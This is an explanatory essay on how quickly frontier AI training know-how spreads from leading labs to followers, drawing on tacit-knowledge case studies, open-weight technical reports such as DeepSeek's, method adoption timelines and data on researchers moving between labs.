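# How fast the know-how for training frontier AI models spreads beyond the leading labs

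## What training know-how is and why its spread matters for tracking researchers

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date. Only a few companies, the leading labs, train such models. They usually work out a new method first, and other developers, the follower labs, reach the same method or level of capability months or years later. To catch up, a follower needs money and compute (the computing power used for experiments, training and running models). It also needs training know-how, which is everything a team must know to turn compute and data into a frontier model, from formulas in published papers to skills people learn only by doing the work.

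Some people want a government or an international body to keep a personnel registry, an official list of the people able to help train frontier models. They argue that a limit on frontier training would be hard to enforce if nobody knew who could do the work elsewhere. But a list only records who has the skills at one time, so its value depends on how fast new people learn them. It would go out of date slowly if learning took ten years, but if learning took one year, it would soon be missing most of the people able to do the work.

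### The stages of training

Engineers first gather an enormous amount of text and computer code as training data, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to keep. Raw text costs little compared with computing power. The hard part is knowing which filters and proportions make a better model, and teams mostly learn this by training small models on different mixtures and comparing the results.

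The next step is pretraining. The model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, and software changes these numbers step by step so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The team must choose the size of the network, the amount of text and the size of each adjustment in advance, and it has to infer good values from small trial runs because the full run costs too much to repeat.

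Post-training makes the pretrained network useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt determines how its parameters change. The model learns to reason at length and use software tools at this stage. The team needs to know how to write tasks of the right difficulty and score them so that the model can't get a high score without doing the task properly.

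All of this runs on thousands of chips that exchange results continually. Infrastructure engineers need to know how to divide one model among many chips, keep the chips busy and resume quickly when one breaks.

### Rebuilding a model and getting a copy

The "spread" of AI may mean that more people can use a model or that more people can make one. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) defines diffusion as an actor acquiring an existing artifact of AI research, such as a trained model, code, a dataset or an algorithmic insight. An artifact can diffuse because its makers publish it, someone else replicates it, or someone makes a small change to a known method and gets something as good. Two groups may also have the same idea independently.

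Cottier counts a model as replicated only if the developer starts from random parameters, uses an identical architecture, and comes within 2% of the original model's performance on the same benchmarks. Running a finished model is far easier. Rethink Priorities estimated that one very good computer science graduate with one relevant course and three months to spare could run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the size of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020. To replicate GPT-3 on a compute budget of about $10 million, a developer would have needed roughly four people with two years of collective full-time experience in training language models of at least a billion parameters. On $2 million, it would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. Know-how can therefore replace some compute, because a skilled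 team wastes fewer training runs.

Downloading a model adds a user but does not by itself increase the number of people who could train the next one, which is the number a registry would try to capture. The definition also leaves a gap for a registry because it covers artifacts, and an engineer's skill is not an artifact. Cottier treated expertise as a factor that helps or hinders diffusion, and set aside staff leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have played a part in the cases studied.

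### Four kinds of know-how

Some training know-how can be written down as a recipe. In 2022 the AI lab DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which give the best model size and amount of training text for the compute available. A Rethink Priorities study estimated that a developer who followed them could match GPT-3 for about a third of the compute cost of the original design. Anyone who read the paper could apply the result that week. How soon a recipe spreads therefore depends on when the lab decides to publish it. The same study estimated that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper by four months and that DeepMind held back the paper on Gopher, its own early large model, by nine.

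Code spreads almost as easily. Megatron-LM, free software from the chipmaker Nvidia, splits the training of one large model across many chips. A team that downloads it avoids much difficult engineering, though it still has to make the software run well on its own machines. Cottier ranked the release of open-source tools for large-scale training third among the factors that sped up developers who followed GPT-3 with similar models. He also described a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of tools, datasets and smaller models leads to the spread of the large model.

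Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down and passes mainly through practice and personal contact. If a model's error suddenly jumps three weeks into a training run, the cause may be a bad batch of text, a faulty chip or adjustments to the model that are too large, or the error may settle again without intervention. An engineer who has watched many runs will often guess right but may be unable to explain the guess. This kind of skill should spread only as fast as labs hire and train people, or as new teams learn from their own mistakes.

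Finally, training know-how includes knowledge of what failed. Rethink Priorities estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in compute and that the whole project, including preliminary experiments and trial and error, cost about $49 million. Both figures are rough, but if they are close, most of the compute went to work other than the final run, and a newcomer who knew which experiments had failed could have avoided part of that expense. Labs have little reason to publish their failures. But a failure can often be described in a sentence, so someone who changes employer may be able to pass it on in the first week, long before the new team has absorbed that person's skill.

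### Lasers, bombs and tacit knowledge

The classic evidence on how much tacit knowledge can slow a follower who has the written material comes from a study of lasers. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to laboratories in Britain. The device was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of it, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to.

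Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, and none had succeeded. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had hired someone from there. Four of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped involved a person moving between laboratories for a long period.

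Some of these omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article shows that its authors have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". More often the inventors did not know which details mattered. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gave the example of a heavy capacitor. A builder with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes of current) was too high and the laser did not work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor held up close to the electrode in a metal frame.

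Ignorance could also make the task look harder than it was. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curves that its source had supplied as equations. Another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly by hand from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that talking to each other would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

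This study covers one device and a handful of laboratories, and it does not show that written instructions are useless. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though one American group that used it began by telephoning its authors. Some laboratories also did not need a teacher. A British government laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians did.

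Nuclear weapons design is a larger case with much higher stakes. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996), writing with Graham Spinardi, drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. By the 1980s American designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they still relied on judgment about when to trust them. According to the interviewees, a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put the whole craft into a classified textbook and failed. Estimates of the number of experienced American designers in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to about seventy. A registry of them would have been short and would have stayed accurate for years.

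The history of how the atomic bomb spread gives less support to a registry of researchers, because a complete list of everyone who had worked on the American bomb would have included no one from the Soviet design team. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took five years to make its copy, even though more than twenty of its people had worked at Los Alamos. None of them knew, for instance, how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. Missing skill was not the only cause of these delays. The Soviet Union also had to build an entire nuclear industry, and the British programme struggled to get staff released from other government work.

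Los Alamos put a lot of work into a gun-type plutonium bomb before giving up the design in July 1944, because plutonium from reactors would have set off the chain reaction too early. Knowing about dead ends like this one helped the Soviet team. It had Fuchs's material and an official American report, so it felt able to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

MacKenzie also reported reasons to doubt that the skill is strictly local. The first test by each new nuclear state seems to have succeeded, and some of the designers' testimony came from people fighting a ban on nuclear testing, who had a reason to stress how much their judgment mattered. In the Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified sources,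 and they succeeded on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accepted that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Tacit knowledge seems to matter most for sophisticated designs that leave little room for error.

Frontier training resembles this work in that full-size runs are expensive and a team gets few of them. But practice is much easier to get. A weapons designer had to wait for a nuclear test, while an AI researcher can train a small model in an afternoon and watch the error fall. For that reason alone, ten years is probably far too high an estimate of how long it takes to learn to train models.

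### How fast industrial technology reaches rivals

Ordinary industry provides a more modest baseline. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic survey of how soon companies' technical information reaches their competitors, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how the product or process worked generally got out within about a year.

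Know-how spreads partly because engineers talk to each other. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, observed that much specialised know-how is never published, so an engineer who lacks it must either develop it or ask someone who has it, and the people most likely to have it often work for a competitor.

Even with the information, imitators still need considerable time and money, as an earlier study by Mansfield and colleagues showed. The study, which Mansfield summarised in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, covered 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators needed about 70% of the innovator's time, counted from the start of applied research to the product's launch, and about 65% of the innovator's cost. The times varied widely, and for half of the products the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's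 time or longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, imitating cost at least as much as innovating. In these cases, the innovator often had better know-how, which came from long experience with related products and was not disclosed in any patent.

Other measures give slower speeds. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to track ideas between American firms and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after someone has built on an idea and published the result, so a rival may have understood the idea well before citing it.

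If AI developers behaved like the firms Mansfield studied, a follower would know how a leading lab's new method worked about a year after the lab had it. The follower would then need somewhat less time than the lab had spent to produce something comparable. Once the follower succeeded, a registry made when the method was new would begin to miss capable people.

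## Technical reports and code from open-weight developers

Developers of open-weight models often publish a technical report with the model. The companies in Mansfield's survey could expect rivals to learn how a new product worked within about a year, but these developers release much of that information immediately. Two reports from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, show how much a reader can learn. The first, published in December 2024, describes V3, a general language model. The second, published in January 2025, describes R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3's pretrained network to reason. DeepSeek later expanded the R1 report, so some of the details below were published after the model.

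### The design of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word), because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small subnetworks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Each of these layers also has one expert that processes every token.

Routers tend to overuse a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another solution. The router gives each expert a score for the token, adds a small bias to the score and picks the eight experts with the highest totals. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. DeepSeek even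 gave the size of the change, which was 0.001 per step for the first 14.3 trillion tokens of training text and zero for the last 500 billion.

V3 also uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced with its V2 model in May 2024. Attention is the operation that lets a model draw on earlier parts of a text. It works through many parallel units called heads, and each head normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. With long texts, this store takes up a great deal of chip memory. Latent attention stores one short list per token instead:

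$$c_t = W^{D} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's internal representation of token $t$, and $W^{D}$ is a learned matrix that shrinks it. When the model needs the keys and values, it rebuilds them with two more learned matrices:

$$k_t = W^{UK} c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{UV} c_t$$

V3 has 128 heads with 128 numbers in each key and each value, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 512, plus 64 that carry positional information, or about one fifty-seventh as many. An engineer with these equations and sizes can program the method without talking to anyone at DeepSeek.

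### Number formats and the training schedule

DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed of the usual 16-bit format. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so the software has to rescale numbers to fit. If one number is far bigger than the rest, rescaling can push the small ones to zero. DeepSeek therefore rescaled in small groups, so that an outlier would affect only its own group. It used strips of 128 numbers for the signals passing through the network and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. It also warned that training became unstable when it used the square blocks for the signals too.

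Another problem was that Nvidia's H800 chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up the 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's engineers got around this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. They then compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models over about a trillion tokens, and the training error differed by less than 0.25%. In Collins's laser study, people learned this kind of detail by visiting or telephoning a working laboratory, whereas a reader of the V3 report can learn it in a few minutes.

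The report describes the training schedule in just as much detail. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rose from zero to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and stayed there until the model had processed 10 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then lowered it to a tenth of that value over 4.3 trillion tokens and finished the last 500 billion at two low, constant rates. It increased the number of text sequences in each step from 3,072 to 15,360 over the first 469 billion tokens. DeepSeek first trained on passages of about 4,000 tokens, then extended the length to 32,000 and then 128,000 in two phases of 1,000 steps each.

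Knowing even one training schedule that worked helps a follower, and DeepSeek's worked well. The company reported no unrecoverable jumps in error and never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

### How DeepSeek trained R1 to reason

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm it had first published in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. GRPO avoids this network by comparing several attempts at the same question.

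For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a program gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The "advantage" of an answer is how much better it did than the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right four times, earning 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and give no reason to favour any answer over another, so a team needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

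The software then adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The clip function limits the gain from moving the ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, so that one batch of answers does not change the model too much. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that difference.

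A programmer could write GRPO from the formula but would still have to find settings that work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the ones DeepSeek used: 32 questions per step, 16 answers per question, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a $\beta$ of 0.001 and a new reference copy every 400 steps. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, while 0.2 is a common choice with PPO. DeepSeek found that a low value could cut off the training signal from many tokens, so a reader who began with the usual value might have got a worse model without knowing why.

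A program rewarded the model for matching the known answer to a mathematics problem or writing code that passed test cases, and for using the required format. DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero this way, without showing it worked examples of reasoning beforehand. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

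To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then trained it on about 800,000 further examples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1's AIME score was only 59.0% after the readable examples, rose to 74.0% after the first round of reinforcement learning and ended at 79.8%. A lab following this method can use the intermediate scores to check whether its own training is on track. Renting the chips for these steps would have cost about $294,000, on top of the cost of training V3.

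DeepSeek also reported some problems. It used a neural network to score answers for helpfulness, because no simple program can check whether writing is good. When the model was trained on these scores for too long, they kept rising while its results on programming contests got worse. DeepSeek therefore used the scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long.

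### What the reports leave out

DeepSeek disclosed far less about its data. It reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, with a larger share of mathematics and programming than V2, more languages and less duplication. It did not give the proportions or the filtering rules, so a lab trying to follow it still has to do most of the data work on its own.

The reports also omit most of the experiments. DeepSeek put V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. It said this excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek gave no total for the whole project of the kind Rethink Priorities estimated for GPT-3, so V3's low price is a poor guide to what it would cost a newcomer to get to the same point.

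The R1 paper names 18 core contributors, describes what each of them did, and marks the people on its author list who have since left. An official could start a personnel registry from lists like this one, but the registry would leave out the engineers elsewhere who learned from the paper.

### Fully open models and the reports of 2026

A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its OLMo 2 models with all the training data, the code, the recipes, the training logs and thousands of copies of the models saved during training (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). A student can change one data filter, restart from a saved copy and compare the result with the original logs. Such experiments give students practice, which should teach them some of the tacit knowledge that a report leaves out.

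*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute's next release, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, nearly matched Qwen 3, one of the best open-weight models of that size, from the Chinese company Alibaba, despite training on only about a sixth as many tokens. So anyone can now study the whole process of making a fairly capable reasoning model. But the largest open-weight models of 2026 have at least fifty times as many parameters, and some problems appear only at that scale.

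In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek explained how it fixed a cause of unstable training. In most language models, each layer adds its output to a single signal running through the network. Other researchers had proposed "hyper-connections", which use several parallel signals and mix them at every layer. DeepSeek found that training often became numerically unstable when it stacked many of these layers. It fixed this by allowing no negative numbers in the mixing matrix and making every row and column add up to one, which stops the mixing from amplifying the signal. The report also gives the procedure, which is to make all the entries positive and then rescale the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. A team that had read only the original proposal might have discovered the instability in the middle of an expensive run.

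The V4 report is still brief about data. It has more than 50 pages, and less than one covers how DeepSeek built its training data.

Other Chinese developers also published detailed methods in 2026. In February, *GLM-5* (2026) introduced new reinforcement learning algorithms for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The GLM-5 team also adapted its software to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's. Moonshot AI was slower to share details of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3. At launch it did not disclose the training data or methods, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* noted. According to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), published on 27 July, new designs and better training and data recipes made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its predecessor, K2. The full 47-page report covers data, architecture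 and training, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

### From first publication to another developer's model

Other developers may not be able to use a published method well. One way to measure how fast it spreads is to count the months from publication until another developer uses it in a large model of its own.

Muon is a good example because it started outside the large companies. It is an optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW, the usual optimizer, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately, while Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters and evens out the update so that no single direction dominates. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in a blog post in late 2024, after testing it on small models. *MuonAll* (2025) explains that Moonshot's researchers adapted it to larger models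 by adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjusting the size of the updates for different matrices. In February 2025 they released a 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on 5.7 trillion tokens.

Five months later, Moonshot used Muon on a model with a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Muon made training unstable and that Moonshot added a technique called QK-Clip to prevent this. The full run on 15.5 trillion tokens then finished without any sudden jumps in error. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 the following year.

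Moonshot adopted latent attention from DeepSeek. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes K2's attention as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. The newsletter arxiviq reports in *Kimi K3* that Moonshot still used a version of the technique in about a quarter of K3's layers. Meta adopted GRPO in early 2025 for SWE-RL, a method for training models to fix software.

| Method | First publication | Use by another developer | Months between |
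|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Meta's SWE-RL, by March 2025 | At most 13 |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues, late 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 to 9 |
| Muon with Moonshot's changes | Moonshot, February 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, by June 2026 | At most 16 |

A published method took roughly seven to sixteen months to reach another developer's model. Learning the method probably took less time, because a large model takes months to plan and train. Moonshot had Muon working on its 16-billion-parameter model within about four months of Muon's first publication. Developers may also wait for proof that a method works at scale. K2 came out 14 months after DeepSeek first published latent attention, but only seven months after DeepSeek showed that the method worked in a model as large as V3.

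These examples probably overstate how fast methods usually spread, since all three methods were successes that others wanted to copy. Other developers may have used them before the dates in the table. Four intervals are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that a useful published method reaches a rival's large model in about a year.

### Shared training software

Published software shortens this time further. Nvidia released Megatron-LM in 2019, when few teams knew how to train a model too large for one chip's memory. The software splits the large matrices in each layer across several chips, which each do part of the multiplication and then combine their results. Later versions can also place different layers on different chips. When someone adds a new method to the shared code, every other user gets a working version of it.

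General shared software is enough to get a follower started, but matching DeepSeek's efficiency would still take skilled engineers. DeepSeek wrote its own training framework, HAI-LLM, from scratch. V3's experts were spread across many machines, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers overlapped the two and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. They also saved enough memory to avoid the overhead of splitting individual matrices among chips, the technique Megatron-LM is best known for.

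### American companies read the reports too

DeepSeek built on a lot of American research. The basic design of its models comes from a 2017 Google paper, and GRPO is a modification of PPO, which OpenAI published the same year. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens at a time instead of one, a variation on an idea Meta researchers had published in 2024.

Ideas also travel back to the United States. In *Dion* (2025), published two months after Moonshot's paper on Muon, Microsoft researchers asked whether Muon would still be practical for a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. They could work this out because Meta had published how it divided Llama 3's training among its chips. In theory Muon would add only about 0.5% to the computation, but the existing version would repeat some calculations on many chips. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (July 2026) reported that Muon consistently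 matched or beat AdamW in tests on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters, the smaller from Nvidia's Nemotron family.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their training for outsiders to know which of these methods they use. But these labs can read the reports for free, and they have more compute than the followers to test the methods. Open publication may therefore help the leading labs as much as the followers, so the gap between them won't necessarily shrink. Either way, more people learn the methods, and their number is what matters for a registry.

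### Leading labs publish less

The leading labs used to be more open. OpenAI described GPT-3's size and training data in some detail in 2020, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training method and the composition of its data. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically important. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind employees in London were increasingly frustrated by legally binding restrictions on what they could say in public.

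Some earlier publication delays were at least as long as a six-month embargo, including the one Rethink Priorities estimated for the Gopher paper. If a published method takes about a year to reach another developer's large model, the embargo would extend the total to about a year and a half. Never publishing is a much stronger barrier, because other developers then have to rediscover the method or learn it from someone who has worked at the lab.

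While the leading labs kept their methods secret, the major Chinese open-weight developers continued to publish in 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the GLM team all released reports on their newest models, though Moonshot at first held back some details of K3. Other developers also kept releasing new open models. In November, *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduced a family of models whose 375-billion-parameter version ranked first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and tool use. If developers like these stopped publishing, followers would depend much more on hiring people who already knew the methods.

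## Researchers moving between labs

A trailing lab can learn unpublished methods by hiring someone from a leading lab. Researchers change employers often enough for much know-how to spread this way, but most figures on their moves cover research staff in general, only some of whom could help train a frontier model.

### How many researchers move

In August 2026 Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar technical staff, but not managers and executives, who include some of the people who know a lab's methods best. It may also have missed staff who share little about their careers online.

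*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's comparison of how many people each company hired with how many left. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio can fall even if people are no more eager to leave. If a company hires the same number every year while its staff grows, more people will leave because more people work there.

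Most of the people who left DeepMind in the year before the study went to a direct competitor. Anthropic hired 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. Others left to start companies.

Many of these people knew little about training language models. Only 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined specialised in language models or multimodal systems (which also handle images or sound). If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, although Zeki described the difference in percentages as a net loss of expertise.

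DeepMind has tried to slow the movement of its researchers to competitors. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described reports that DeepMind was enforcing noncompete clauses of six to 12 months on some AI researchers, who kept their normal salaries but had no active work. A recruit who has waited a year knows methods that are a year old, although their skill should last longer. California law voids most noncompete clauses, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot do the same with their staff there.

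Zeki also found that, since 2022, research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. A company that grows by 152% has 252 people at the end of the year for every 100 at the start, so at least 60% of its staff have been there for less than a year. At OpenAI's rate, about half the staff would be that new.

Since the three labs cannot all have grown this way by hiring from each other, many of their recruits must have come from universities, other technology companies or smaller AI developers. Those who learned frontier training probably learned it on the job. Labs may therefore spread more know-how by teaching their own recruits than by losing staff to competitors.

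### How long they stay

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of recruits were still at a company two years after joining it. Anthropic kept 80% of them, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of these recruits a year and OpenAI about 18%.

| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 | Recruits still there after two years |
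|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | No figure | 64% (whole company) |

The retention figures cover 2023 and 2024, before Meta's 2025 hiring campaign, so they may be too high for the labs Meta recruited from. They also include employees of every kind, and Meta's figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, and some leave out dates or forget to update them.

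SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. Part of this difference comes from DeepMind having far more people who could leave.

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, used much better records to study an earlier period. They linked published papers to US Census Bureau employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Pay is one likely reason. By 2021, the best-paid 1% in industry earned about $1.94 million a year in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% at universities.

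Within three years of moving to industry, researchers' output of papers fell by about 65% relative to that of similar researchers who had moved between universities, while their patents increased more than sixfold. An official who looked for experts by reading recent papers would lose track of many people just as they began to learn industrial methods.

The census data cannot show how often people moved from one lab to another, because the study tracked moves from universities to industry. The study also ended a year before ChatGPT came out. Its definition of an AI researcher covers anyone who published mainly in AI or a neighbouring field, a far larger group than the people who can train a frontier model.

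### Authors who leave after a landmark paper

*LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's first Llama models in February 2023 and reported that one with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests. Its 14 authors clearly had the relevant skill when they wrote it, and by May 2025 only three of them still worked at Meta, according to Business Insider. Many of the others had joined or founded competitors, most visibly the French company Mistral. Aurélien Rodriguez went to Cohere, another developer of language models, according to TechRepublic's *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*

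DeepMind kept the team behind AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, together for longer. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 authors it counted on the 2021 paper, or 45%, had left by August 2026, five years after publication. Meta lost 79% of its Llama authors in a little over two years.

Both figures probably overstate normal turnover, because a famous paper shows recruiters whom to approach. One departure can also lead to others. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed soon after.

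Some researchers move into frontier training without changing employer. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the preceding year, some of them to Gemini, its main family of language models. A list of language-model specialists made in 2021 would probably have left these researchers out because they worked on proteins.

### How much insiders know

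Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and helped invent the network design behind nearly all language models, left Google for OpenAI in the same month as Jumper. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* argued that the most sought-after researchers offer things that papers and code don't contain: knowledge of which ideas are worth pursuing, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists.

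This is mostly tacit knowledge. Recruits may also know specific secrets, and people close to the labs disagree about how much these are worth.

Buck Shlegeris argued in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that insiders have only a small advantage. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and regularly talks to staff at the leading labs. He guessed that taking a job at a frontier company and seeing its private information would be as useful to him as staying outside and knowing now what he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

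His main evidence was that open-weight models were not far behind the best closed ones, even though their developers had less compute and worse data. He reasoned that the gap would have been larger if the leading labs had many decisive secrets. But he acknowledged that open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, a technique called distillation, so their models may be close in capability while their methods are further behind.

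Shlegeris described some important secrets. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. OpenAI also kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method, which was to apply reinforcement learning to a model's written reasoning.

He was asking which information would help make AI safe, so his estimate doesn't measure what a follower would gain by hiring an insider. He thought it mattered little for safety that developers keep their mixture of training data secret. It probably does matter to a team trying to match a leading lab. Even DeepSeek published little about its data, and someone who had worked on choosing a training mixture could save a new employer many experiments.

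Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a much higher value on secrets in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in methods is equivalent to having about ten times as much compute. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default and argued that keeping their secrets could give them the equivalent of 10 to 100 times as much compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code.

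Both men wanted tighter security at the labs, and Amodei's company profits if others believe its methods are valuable. But the arithmetic behind the claim is reasonable. If a short piece of code halves the cost of a $200 million training run, a competitor can save $100 million by learning it.

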